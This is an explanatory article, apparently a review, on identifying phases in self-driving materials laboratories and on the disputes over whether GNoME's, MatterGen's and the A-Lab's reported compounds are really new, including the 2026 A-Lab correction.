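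Chang and colleagues tested these probabilities on simulated patterns with three levels of noise. For example, if a method is well calibrated, answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. After the researchers adjusted each method at the middle noise level, CrystalShift's calibration error at the other two levels was 3 to 50 times lower than that of two neural networks, including the 2021 network by Szymanski and colleagues.

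However, the user has to supply the list of candidate phases, and every phase in this test was on the list. The method divides probability only among combinations from that list, so it can give a wrong answer a high probability if the true phase is missing.

In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*, Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026) used CrystalShift to guide a laboratory that heats thin oxide films with a laser. A Gaussian process that takes in the expected amount of each phase and its uncertainty is used to choose the next experiment. An ambiguous pattern therefore influences the search less than a clear one. Experts prepare the list of candidate phases, can remove phases from it during the run, and can correct misidentified patterns.

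### Which second measurement settles which ambiguity

A longer scan can reveal a weak phase, as it did in Dara's first test. But if two structures give nearly the same pattern, the laboratory needs a different kind of measurement.

To distinguish phases with the same structure but different compositions, Fei and colleagues suggest elemental analysis with an electron microscope. In energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS), the electron beam makes each element emit X-rays at characteristic energies. The measurement should target individual grains, because the average over the whole sample mostly reflects the proportions of the starting powders. In the six-element sample, a grain with silicon and oxygen but no metals would support SiO₂ as the third phase. Al₂CoO₄ would be harder to confirm because one of the main phases, a solid solution of LiCoO₂ and LiAlO₂, also contains cobalt and aluminium,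 and standard EDS detectors do not detect lithium.

Neutron diffraction can distinguish neighbouring elements that scatter X-rays almost equally. Neutrons scatter mainly from atomic nuclei, and manganese and chromium nuclei have scattering lengths of opposite sign, so exchanging the two elements changes the peak heights considerably. Neutrons are also better than X-rays at locating light atoms, such as lithium and oxygen, beside heavy ones. But the measurement requires a reactor or an accelerator, so an ordinary self-driving laboratory cannot include it in an overnight loop of experiments.

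The laboratory can measure how much glass a sample contains by mixing in a known amount of a crystalline standard and repeating the X-ray measurement. Suppose the standard makes up 20% of the mixture but refinement gives 25%. Then 20/25, or 80%, of the mixture is crystalline and the other 20% is glass, which is a quarter of the original sample.

Electron diffraction can help when the unit cell or the arrangement of the atoms is in doubt. It can examine single grains too small for ordinary X-ray work and detect weak reflections that help distinguish ordered from disordered crystals. *Analysis of diffuse scattering in electron diffraction data* describes an orange pigment for which several models with different stacking of the molecular layers gave very similar X-ray powder patterns. Electron diffraction gave the unit cell and the overall packing, and DFT gave the precise atomic positions.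 Schlesinger and colleagues compared their four rival structures with data from solid-state nuclear magnetic resonance, which probes the surroundings of particular nuclei, and with the pair distribution function, which describes the distances between atoms.

Single-crystal X-ray diffraction is usually the most reliable way to determine an unknown structure, because it separates many reflections that overlap in a powder pattern. However, it requires a larger crystal than most furnace powders contain. The result also applies only to that one crystal, so the laboratory still needs the powder pattern to find out how much of the product has the same structure.

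## Deciding whether the compound is new: the GNoME and MatterGen disputes

A laboratory can identify its product correctly and still be wrong to call it new. Novelty depends on which earlier compounds count as the same compound. Chemists use at least four tests to decide this, and the tests often give different results.

### Four tests of novelty

The easiest novelty test to automate is checking whether a compound is missing from a database. Software compares the structure with every entry and reports a new compound if none matches, so it mislabels known compounds as new when the database lacks them. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, proposed Cr₂MoO₆ as a new compound, although chemists had published a high-pressure synthesis of it in 1978. When a referee pointed this out, MatterGen's developers replied in the *Peer Review File* for their paper that the Inorganic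 Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) had no entry for it.

A new composition is not strong evidence that a compound is new, because a single solid solution covers a continuous range of compositions. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, points out that anyone can predict an unlimited number of "new" compounds within one solid solution, such as Ta₀.₅₂Cr₀.₄₈O₂ and Ta₀.₄₉Cr₀.₅₁O₂. Replacing an element with a chemically similar one also gives a new formula. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, compared 5,000 publicly released GNoME predictions with the compounds added to the ICSD since 1980. None had the same formula as a recorded compound, but 76.8% had the same proportions as one, with other elements substituted.

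Requiring a new structure type is much stricter and would exclude most real discoveries. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the ICSD's 167,500 entries into groups of similar structures and followed 16,582 formulas as chemists reported them. About 83% joined an existing group. In the 2010s, only 2.6% of ICSD entries started a new group. The test can also accept mistaken predictions, because an impossible structure has no precedent either. GNoME's list includes TbSmF₃₀, which contains loose fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found no known fluoride with this feature and consider the compound highly improbable at ordinary pressure.

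The fourth test is whether the compound has a distinct property. Cheetham and Seshadri want a predicted material to be novel, credible and useful, and they would call a compound a material only once it has shown some function. Used alone, this test would count a known compound as new if nobody had measured the property before, or if the sample differed only because it was porous or impure. It can also exclude a new compound that has no use yet. Still, usefulness may matter more than novelty, since Cheetham and Seshadri found in an earlier study that most major advances in materials came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew.

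Juelsholt's rule for solid solutions combines several of these tests. A new composition counts as a discovery if nobody has considered that combination of elements, that structure or that region of the phase diagram before, or if the exact composition improves a property.

### How a known disordered compound comes to look new

The most common error in the database test is counting a predicted ordered crystal as new when it is really a known disordered one. There are many ways to order the atoms of one disordered compound, and each gives a calculated structure with its own entry, often with lower symmetry than the real crystal. None of these structures matches the experimental record exactly, so they all appear new in a simple comparison.

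DFT energies are for absolute zero, where the ordering with the lowest energy is the stable one, however small its advantage. Heat favours disorder, because atoms can be disordered in far more ways than they can be ordered. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, give the entropy gained by mixing elements at random over N sites:

ΔS = −Nk Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and xᵢ is the fraction of the sites that element i occupies. For two elements in equal amounts, both fractions are ½ and the entropy gain is k ln 2 per site, or 0.0000597 eV per kelvin. Multiplied by the temperature, this lowers the free energy by 0.018 eV per mixed site at 300 K, about room temperature, and by 0.076 eV at 1,273 K (1,000 °C), a common furnace temperature. If ordering the atoms lowers the energy by less than this, the disordered crystal is more stable.

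Databases list energies per atom, so the threshold depends on the fraction of atoms on mixed sites. GNoME's TbSmSeO₂ has terbium and samarium on separate sites. They have the same charge and similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 Å), so they could easily share sites. Two of the five atoms in the formula would then be on mixed sites, and the entropy of mixing would lower the free energy by 0.007 eV per atom at 300 K and 0.030 eV per atom at 1,273 K.

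An ordered arrangement of atoms can be stable at room temperature and still never form. Suppose ordering lowers the energy by 0.05 eV per mixed site. This saving balances the entropy of random mixing at 0.05/(k ln 2), or about 840 K. A sample made at 1,273 K therefore starts out disordered, and it becomes ordered only if its atoms can still change places below 840 K. In many oxides they move too slowly, and the disorder freezes in. The estimate is rough because it assumes random mixing. Peng and Zhong note that some pairs of neighbouring atoms are often more common than chance would predict, even in crystals that are disordered on average.

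### GNoME's predictions and its critics

Google DeepMind presented GNoME in *Nature* in November 2023. The system uses neural networks to pick promising crystals and DFT to calculate their energies. The paper reported 2.2 million structures below the existing convex hull. Because these structures also compete with one another, only about 381,000 remained on the updated hull. The paper called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

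Cheetham and Seshadri, two experimental chemists, looked through 250 entries in a public archive of GNoME structures, then drew ten at random from the full list, which had 384,870 entries when they downloaded it. Their main objection was artificial ordering, especially of the rare-earth elements, which are so similar that they nearly always mix. For example, if terbium, holmium and erbium share their positions in Tb₁₆HoEr₃Ir₁₂, they can be written as one element, Ln, which simplifies the formula to Ln₂₀Ir₁₂, or Ln₅Ir₃. Chemists have already made compounds of that type with almost every rare earth. The predicted unit cell measures 10.92 by 6.38 Å, close to the 10.91 by 6.30 Å of the known Tb₅Ir₃.

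The same problem appears in the symmetries of the full list. Putting similar atoms on separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry and often removes its centre of symmetry. The four most common space groups in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they account for 35% of the structures. Only one of the 24 most common space groups in the ICSD lacks one, and it accounts for 1%.

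Cheetham and Seshadri found a known structure for each of the ten random entries, usually with higher symmetry. In Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, for example, hafnium, niobium and zirconium would probably share positions. Together they make up 16 atoms, alongside 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, which are the proportions of the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N. But several of the matches are to compounds of different elements, so they show that the structure types were known, not that chemists had already made all ten compounds. The sample is also small enough that, even though all ten matched, up to 26% of the list could have new structure types, at 95% confidence.

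About 41,700 entries, or 11% of the list, contain radioactive promethium, actinium, protactinium, technetium, neptunium or plutonium. A tonne of uranium contains less than a milligram of actinium, so a new actinium compound is unlikely to become a useful material. Cheetham and Seshadri considered the overall compositions credible and expected the list to include some strikingly new compounds, although they had not found any. In their view, GNoME had proposed compounds but had not produced any new materials.

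In a statement to 404 Media for *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*, Google DeepMind wrote, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It added that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, gave the number as 736 in slides from October 2024. The slides also describe new chlorides of four elements, which another group made using GNoME's predicted stabilities.

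The 736 compounds are good evidence that many of GNoME's stability predictions are right. Chemists have never tried to make most of the other compounds on the list, so the 736 compounds' share of it, about 0.2%, is not a success rate. Chemists who made a compound independently did not need GNoME's prediction, so the total is not a count of GNoME's discoveries either. The chlorides are better evidence that the list can lead chemists to something new, but there are only a few of them.

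Both AI-based and conventional DFT searches produce artificial ordering, because they calculate with fully ordered cells. Nguyen and colleagues found that 36.4% of the GNoME sample fell within structure groups known by 2010, compared with 35.8% of the purely theoretical entries in the Materials Project and 60.6% of the compounds that chemists reported after 2010. Google selected the GNoME sample by a rule it did not fully describe, so the GNoME percentage may not hold for the whole list.

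### Measuring what the order is worth

Cheetham and Seshadri used chemical judgement to decide which elements would mix, whereas Song, Law and Cheng calculated this in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (September 2026). They first looked for GNoME structures with suspiciously many symmetry-distinct positions, flagging any structure in which the number of these positions divided by the number of atoms in the unit cell exceeded two thirds.

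TbSmSeO₂ shows how the rule works. In the predicted crystal, all five atoms occupy distinct positions, so the ratio is 1 and the structure fails. If terbium and samarium mix, the crystal regains its centre of symmetry, which makes the two metal atoms equivalent to each other and likewise the two oxygens. The five atoms then occupy only three distinct positions, so the ratio is 0.6 and the structure passes.

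Song and colleagues applied the rule to 5,000 structures drawn at random from GNoME's released data, and 40.6% failed. Of 150 failures they sampled, 113 contained a pair of elements similar enough to treat as one, such as two rare earths, or zirconium and hafnium. When they gave both elements the same label, 78% of the 113 passed the rule and 79% gained symmetry. The same relabelling did not raise the symmetry of any of the 27 experimental structures with similar pairs. If these proportions hold for the whole release, artificial ordering explains the excess of distinct positions in about 0.406 × (113/150) × 0.78, or 24%, of GNoME's structures.

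They then used DFT to calculate the energy of every distinct arrangement of the similar elements in 23 of the GNoME entries and in ten experimental crystals. Scrambling the order raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 eV per atom in the GNoME entries and 0.036 eV per atom in the experimental crystals. Mixing two elements equally lowers the free energy by at most 0.018 eV per atom at 300 K, even if every atom sits on a mixed site, so the typical experimental ordering can survive at room temperature but the typical GNoME ordering cannot. In 18 of the 23 GNoME entries, a temperature below 300 K was enough to make the different arrangements interchangeable, which was not true of any experimental crystal.

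The 23 entries had all failed the rule and contained a similar pair, so they represent only the suspicious part of GNoME's list. Song and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they chose them from the 113. Within those limits, the result strongly supports Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection. It does not show that the 23 compounds are already known, because it may be that nobody has combined those particular elements in that structure. A chemist who tried would most likely get an ordinary solid solution.

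### MatterGen and TaCr₂O₆

GNoME screens candidate crystals, while MatterGen generates new ones and can target a chosen property. MatterGen is a diffusion model, which starts from a random arrangement of atoms and gradually changes the elements, their positions and the unit cell until they form a plausible crystal. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained it on 607,683 structures and then tested it in the laboratory.

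The MatterGen researchers generated 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target bulk modulus values, 50, 100, 150 and 200 GPa. Bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists being compressed from all sides. Filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content left 75 candidates, and experts chose four to make. One synthesis succeeded, producing TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen had generated for the 200 GPa target. The product had the predicted framework, but tantalum and chromium shared the metal positions at random instead of occupying separate ones.

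#### The bulk modulus

DFT gave 222 GPa for the predicted ordered crystal and 219 GPa for two other orderings. The team could not measure the bulk modulus directly. They pressed a fine tip into the sample to measure its stiffness, or Young's modulus E, and converted the result with

K = E/[3(1 − 2ν)]

where ν, the Poisson ratio, describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. They took ν from DFT as 0.30. Four measurements gave an average K of 158 ± 11 GPa. Zeni and colleagues preferred the highest value, 169 GPa, because the pressed powder probably contained pores, which make it softer.

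The abstract reports a value within 20% of the 200 GPa target. The highest measurement, 169 GPa, is 15.5% below the target, but the average is 21% below. The conversion from stiffness is also sensitive to the Poisson ratio, ν. The stiffness behind the 169 GPa figure would give 147 GPa if ν were 0.27 and 199 GPa if it were 0.33. The result is therefore roughly in line with the target but is not a precise test of the model.

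#### Juelsholt's reanalysis

Juelsholt compared the product with Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂, a disordered oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. Both have the structure of the mineral rutile, and their unit cells differ by 0.03% in one direction and 0.6% in the other. They look different side by side only because the published descriptions use different orientations. Rotating one by 90° makes the atoms coincide to within the measurement error.

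Juelsholt then refitted the diffraction pattern that Zeni and colleagues had published. The last two rows of the table follow from the two fits by arithmetic, assuming tantalum has a charge of 5+.

| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ | Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ |
| Cr₂O₃ impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| χ² of the fit | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the whole sample | 2.1 | 1.8 |
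| Share of the main phase's chromium that must be Cr⁴⁺ | 50% | about 25% |

The difference comes mainly from a setting for how much the atoms vibrate. Vibration weakens the diffraction peaks, and so does replacing heavy tantalum with lighter chromium, so an error in the estimate of one distorts the estimate of the other. Zeni and colleagues' fit used a value of zero for the vibration, which is physically impossible. Juelsholt repeated the fit with several fixed, non-zero values, and even a very small one gave Ta₀.₄₁Cr₀.₅₉O₂.

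Juelsholt's composition is probably closer to the truth, but to get realistic atomic vibrations, Juelsholt had to assume a correction for an instrument that the MatterGen paper does not describe. Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again. Both fits come close to the target's ratio of two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, so even if the starting powders had that ratio, it wouldn't favor either composition. The developers also found Cr³⁺ and Cr⁴⁺ with X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, but both compositions require some of each, and the method examines only the surface.

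Under Juelsholt's rule, the product isn't new with either fitted composition, although the composition affects how close it is to the 1971 compound. Tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of rutile oxides from pure CrO₂ up to about 65% tantalum, and both compositions lie within it. The measured property doesn't support the claim of novelty either, because others have reported 181 GPa for Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂, which is closer to the target than the product's 169 GPa.

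Two of Juelsholt's criticisms go too far. The paper's title describes MatterGen as predicting compounds from its training data. But the training data contained three ordered versions of TaCrO₄, which has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while the disordered 1971 compound was in the larger reference set used to check novelty. Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆. Juelsholt also argues that a good model should have proposed the harder, known compound. But the developers had asked for a bulk modulus of 200 GPa, not maximum hardness, which is a different property.

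#### What the developers had said about disorder

Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so their side of the argument has to come from their earlier writing. They knew about the problem by 2023, when their preprint, *MatterGen*, described a generated crystal, Re₃Ir, as an ordered approximation of an alloy that chemists had already made.

In the first round of peer review, a referee objected that a structure's absence from a database of ordered structures was "certainly not enough" to establish that it was new. MatterGen's developers agreed. They added 117,652 disordered ICSD structures to their reference set and wrote software to recognise when an ordered crystal is a version of a disordered one. The software uses the Hume-Rothery rules, traditional guidelines on which elements can replace each other in a crystal. The referee accepted the change. With the new check,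 61% of MatterGen's structures still counted as new.

The check passed TaCr₂O₆ as new even though the reference set included the 1971 compound. Juelsholt attributes this to the different descriptions of the unit cell. The different proportions of tantalum and chromium are another possible cause. The developers had designed the check to account for disorder, but it failed on the only compound they synthesized.

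Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among MatterGen's published structures and found only a group of iron-based oxides, which the developers had already described as probable ordered versions of disordered oxides. In one of them, Mn₅Fe₃O₈, the predicted cell is 1.965 times as long as it is wide. If the ratio were exactly 2, the structure's calculated diffraction pattern would be identical to that of the disordered crystal.

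The case against TaCr₂O₆ is therefore strong, but we can infer little from it about how often MatterGen's other proposals are new. There is better evidence that the model can propose compounds chemists can make, since it generated more than 2,000 experimentally confirmed ICSD structures that were not in its training data. In the bulk modulus test, 101 generated crystals matched such compounds, and the DFT values for 95 of them differed from the requested values by 23 GPa on average.

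### Checking for disorder before synthesis

Checking whether a target is a known disordered compound before trying to make it can save furnace time. *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. It calls the disordered crystal a parent and its ordered versions children. Ordering removes some of the parent's symmetries, and crystallographers have worked out which space groups can result from which others. The software works backwards from the predicted crystal to more symmetric structures in which several elements share a position, then looks for those structures in the ICSD. The proportions of the elements may differ between parent and child.

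The software was tested on 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making, 22 of which have known disordered parents. Its results matched earlier critics' findings for 16 of the 22, and it found parents for three that the critics had missed. The other three involve atoms spread over several nearby positions, which the software does not handle.

Yamazaki and colleagues found that crystal-generating models that build symmetry into each structure produced ordered versions of known disordered compounds a quarter to half as often as models that place atoms freely. Symmetry-based models also did better under Song and colleagues' rules. Among structures to which the rules could assign charges, 30 to 46% passed when the model used symmetric positions, compared with at most 2.5% when it placed atoms freely. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that MatterGen, which places atoms freely, generates too many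 structures with the lowest possible symmetry.

A known disordered parent is a reason to look more closely at a target, but not to reject it automatically, because some ordered versions are real. For example, the ICSD contains both an ordered form of Cu₂GeS₃, the compound Yamazaki and colleagues use to explain their method, and a disordered parent in which copper and germanium share a position. To distinguish such cases, a laboratory can calculate how much energy the ordering saves, as Song and colleagues did, and compare it with the contribution from the entropy of mixing at the temperature where the atoms stop moving.

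Song and colleagues propose eight rules for screening predicted crystals, including the one about distinct positions. AI agents found them by testing about two million candidate rules on real crystals and on copies the researchers had damaged, for example by squeezing them or swapping atoms. One rule sets a minimum distance between positive and negative ions relative to their radii. Another compares the charge on each atom with the total strength of its bonds. In a test on crystals kept out of the search, the eight rules together caught 91% of the damaged copies. In a separate benchmark, the usual check that no two atoms are too close together caught at most 3.2%.

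The rules also take little computation, about ten minutes of processor time for 10,000 small cells. But 18% of the real crystals failed at least one rule, so a laboratory that rejected every structure that failed would lose many good targets. Deliberate damage may also be easier to detect than the mistakes that generative models make. The rules test whether a structure is plausible, so a known compound can pass all of them.

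TaCr₂O₆ would probably have passed both kinds of check. The predicted crystal is highly symmetric, with only four distinct positions for the 18 atoms in its unit cell, a ratio of 0.22, so it easily passes the rule that so many GNoME structures failed. Its unit cell is also three times as long as the disordered parent's. Yamazaki and colleagues' method mainly covers orderings that fit within the parent's cell, so it might not have matched the two structures. A search of the ICSD for oxides of tantalum and chromium in any proportions would have found the 1972 structure.

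## The dispute over the A-Lab's reported compounds

The dispute over the A-Lab concerned 43 compounds, whereas the one over MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ concerned a single compound. Chemists disagreed about what many of the A-Lab's samples contained and whether the compounds were new. The dispute began within days of the A-Lab paper's publication in November 2023 and led to a formal correction in January 2026.

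### What the original paper claimed

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. A synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product by weight. Two more targets, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄, formed when researchers adjusted the heating by hand, which brought the total to 43.

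The researchers used "new" in two senses. All the targets were new to the laboratory, meaning they were absent from the training data for its recipe models. The researchers also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previously reported synthesis. They had screened the targets using a handbook, a collection of published recipes, and the Materials Project's "theoretical" label, which is meant for compounds absent from the ICSD. They acknowledged that these checks were not exhaustive.

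### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, set out his objections on X and in a letter to *Nature*. He said in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that some of the A-Lab's models were completely different from the measured data. Palgrave then reanalyzed all 43 compounds with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and other chemists. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published the reanalysis as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*.

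"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" tabulates errors for the 36 compounds that, by the A-Lab's own figures, each made up more than half of their sample. It reports at least one error for 35 of them.

| Error | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the diffraction pattern | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where the fit leaves several peaks unexplained |
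| Structure file changed from the prediction | 8 | MgCuP₂O₇, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, whose pattern a known disordered oxide also fits |
| Compound already reported | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, published in 1993 |

The counts add up to 53 because many compounds had more than one error. The 18 poor fits are the most serious errors for identification because they leave the sample's contents uncertain. Of the other 18 compounds, 16 lacked evidence of the predicted ordering, one was already known, and one had no errors.

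For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with four known phases. Two were leftover tin and zirconium oxides. The others were BaSnO₃, at 44% of the sample by weight, and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, at 21%. The latter has the target's composition, with tin and zirconium sharing positions at random. If this fit is right, the sample contained a disordered version of the target, but much less than the half that the A-Lab required.

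The changed structure files resulted from a rule in the original paper. When a predicted structure fitted the data badly and the researchers suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version with the same composition and counted a match as a success. Leeman and colleagues object that this changes the prediction to suit the data. In most of these cases, the ICSD already contained the disordered version.

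X-ray diffraction can sometimes show whether the atoms are ordered. The predicted ordering of nickel and antimony in Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ should produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, but the A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10° and could not have detected it.

The one compound without an error was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the calcium iron phosphate that the A-Lab made by finding a better reaction route. Leeman and colleagues found its diffraction pattern convincing. Mineralogists had described it in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite. In the supplement to their corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues note that this description appeared after they submitted their manuscript. CaFe₂P₂O₉ is the closest the campaign came to a discovery, because the A-Lab made it from a calculated structure and the mineral provided independent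 evidence that the compound exists.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made two other compounds as predicted, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, although the fits for both are poor. Three out of 58 targets would be a success rate of 5%. Other researchers had reported all three compounds by the time the A-Lab paper appeared, so Leeman and colleagues conclude that the paper contained no new materials.

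The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues worked from digitised images of the published plots. Their software did not read the measurement dots reliably, so they reconstructed the data by adding the plotted residual to the plotted fit. They also had to estimate the instrument's peak shapes. They do not claim that their fits are definitive, and for many of the compounds they only list known phases that might match the peaks. This shows that the A-Lab had not ruled out known compounds, but in many cases it does not establish what the sample was.

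### Mg₃NiO₄: an ordinary solid solution

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock-salt structure, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate in a cubic unit cell. The Materials Project predicted a compound, Mg₃NiO₄, in which the two metals occupy separate positions in this structure. The sample discussed here is the pure one researchers obtained by regrinding the A-Lab's product and reheating it to 1,000 °C.

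The A-Lab's researchers reported making the ordered compound, but the measured diffraction pattern lacks a peak that ordered metals would produce. This peak comes from planes of atoms one full cell edge apart. The edge measures 4.203 Å, so Bragg's law puts the peak at 21.1°. In a disordered crystal, the layer of atoms halfway between these planes cancels the peak. The structure file that the researchers published with their fit also described a disordered crystal.

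The length of the cell edge also gives the composition. In a solid solution, it changes roughly in proportion to the mix of elements, a rule called Vegard's law. The edge is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.1718 Å in nickel oxide and 4.20311 Å in the product, so magnesium's share of the metal atoms is

x = (4.20311 − 4.1718)/(4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.74

The target's formula requires 0.75. An error of 0.001 Å in the product's cell edge would change the result by 0.024, so the difference is well within the method's precision.

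The sample was therefore a solid solution of magnesium and nickel oxides with almost exactly the intended composition. Chemists have studied this series of solid solutions for decades. The supplement to the corrected A-Lab paper cites a 1992 study that covers most of the series, including this composition.

The calculated energies suggest why the metals did not order. Forming the ordered compound from the two oxides releases only 11 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C, randomly mixing three magnesium atoms with each nickel atom lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom. The disordered crystal is therefore more stable at that temperature unless disordering the metals requires more than 31 meV per atom, nearly three times the energy released by forming the ordered compound. Leeman and colleagues note that a different synthesis might still produce the ordered version.

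### The lead–antimony pyrochlores: when diffraction can hardly tell

Five of the reported compounds are lead–antimony oxides with the pyrochlore structure, which has two kinds of metal position. Lead occupies one kind, and antimony shares the other with tin, indium, iron, zirconium or hafnium. The Materials Project predicted ordered versions of all five, but a group of chemists had already made the compounds in 1985 and 1986 and described them as disordered.

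Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so exchanging them barely changes the diffraction pattern. The calculated patterns of the predicted Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and the known disordered compound are almost identical, and the extra peaks from ordering are very weak. Indium, with 49 electrons, is similarly hard to distinguish from tin and antimony. Leeman and colleagues also include hafnium in this group, but it has 72 electrons, so its ordering should be easier to detect.

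The unit cell sizes do not suggest new compounds either. The cells in the A-Lab's structure files differ from those of the known compounds by 0.04% for the indium compound and 0.5% for the tin one, with the other three in between. Leeman and colleagues could fit all five patterns with the known disordered structures, adding other known oxides where needed.

A good fit with the disordered structure does not prove that the metals are disordered, but Leeman and colleagues argue, by Occam's razor, that there is no need to infer a new compound when known ones explain the data. That is the right standard here, because only ordering would have made these compounds new, and the A-Lab had no evidence of ordering. The compounds are related to Naples yellow, a family of pigments that the ancient Egyptians knew, including versions with tin.

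### Ceder's reply

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, answered Palgrave's first objections on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder posted more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could fit the patterns better, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

This is a reasonable defence of the A-Lab as a demonstration of automation, but it doesn't support the claim that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds. That claim depends on what the samples contained, not on who analysed them. Leeman and colleagues also rejected a later version of the defence, which held that the A-Lab can quickly prove that a substance can be made before chemists study it in detail. In their view, the published data did not provide that proof.

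Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not part of either team, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was interesting enough to deserve prominent publication. But she thought it suited molecular compounds better than inorganic solids. Changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, whereas an inorganic solid can keep the same structure when one element replaces another. Latturner said that many of the A-Lab's products had identical diffraction patterns, and that its software had treated variants of one compound as separate new ones.

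### The 2026 correction

*Nature* published the *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In a peer-reviewed reanalysis, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues refitted the diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive, because known phases could also account for those patterns. They removed another compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. Leeman and colleagues had already pointed out that chemists reported its exact composition in 1970.

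In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues write that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target. They now state in the main text that either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target counts as a success. They also accept that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively, though they consider it generally reliable for the main phase. The share of recipes that produced their target fell from 37% to 30%. The five compounds removed from the list of successes all came from literature-based recipes, so the number that depended on active learning stayed at six.

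The correction also changed what the researchers claim about novelty. They wrote that their original claims were open to misinterpretation, and that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". This is not convincing, because the original paper made both claims. It stated that 52 targets had no previous synthesis reports, which could only refer to science as a whole. The corrected version omits that statement and replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in the title. But a short summary below the abstract in PubMed Central's copy still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

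### How the counts fit together

The figure 36 appears in both the reanalysis and the correction, but it refers to different sets of compounds.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 | Compounds the original paper credited to the A-Lab alone: 34 that made up more than half of their samples and seven that made up less |
| 43 | The 41, plus Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄, which needed work by hand |
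| 36, in Leeman and colleagues | The 34 above half, plus the two that needed work by hand |
| 40 | The 41, without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| 36, in the correction | The 40, without the four inconclusive results |
| 38 | The correction's 36, plus the two that needed work by hand |

Leeman and colleagues split the 41 into 34 and seven, reporting that the A-Lab's researchers had classed the seven as partial successes. The original total therefore included compounds that fell short of the paper's threshold. Only four of the 40 were inconclusive, so at least three of the correction's 36 must be among the seven. By the original weight estimates, at most 33 of the 36 made up more than half of their samples.

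The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, with 36 successes among the 57 remaining targets. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, Dairaghi describes the drop from 41 to 36 successes as a 12% rate of misattribution, which isn't quite right. One of the five compounds was removed because of the training data. Of the other 40 identifications, four (10%) were inconclusive according to the correction, which doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

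### How much of the original claim survives

Much of the gap between three successes and 36 comes from how each group defined success. Leeman and colleagues required evidence of the predicted ordered compound, while Szymanski and colleagues required a pattern that could not be explained without some version of the target, ordered or disordered. Mg₃NiO₄ meets only Szymanski and colleagues' definition.

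Both definitions are useful. A disordered product with the right composition shows that the A-Lab can plan a route to a solid for which its models had no recipe. But it is not the ordered crystal that was predicted, and its magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties may differ. It also does not confirm the DFT prediction, which was about the energy of the ordered crystal. At furnace temperatures, the entropy of mixing may cause a disordered crystal to form even if the calculated energy of the ordered one is wrong.

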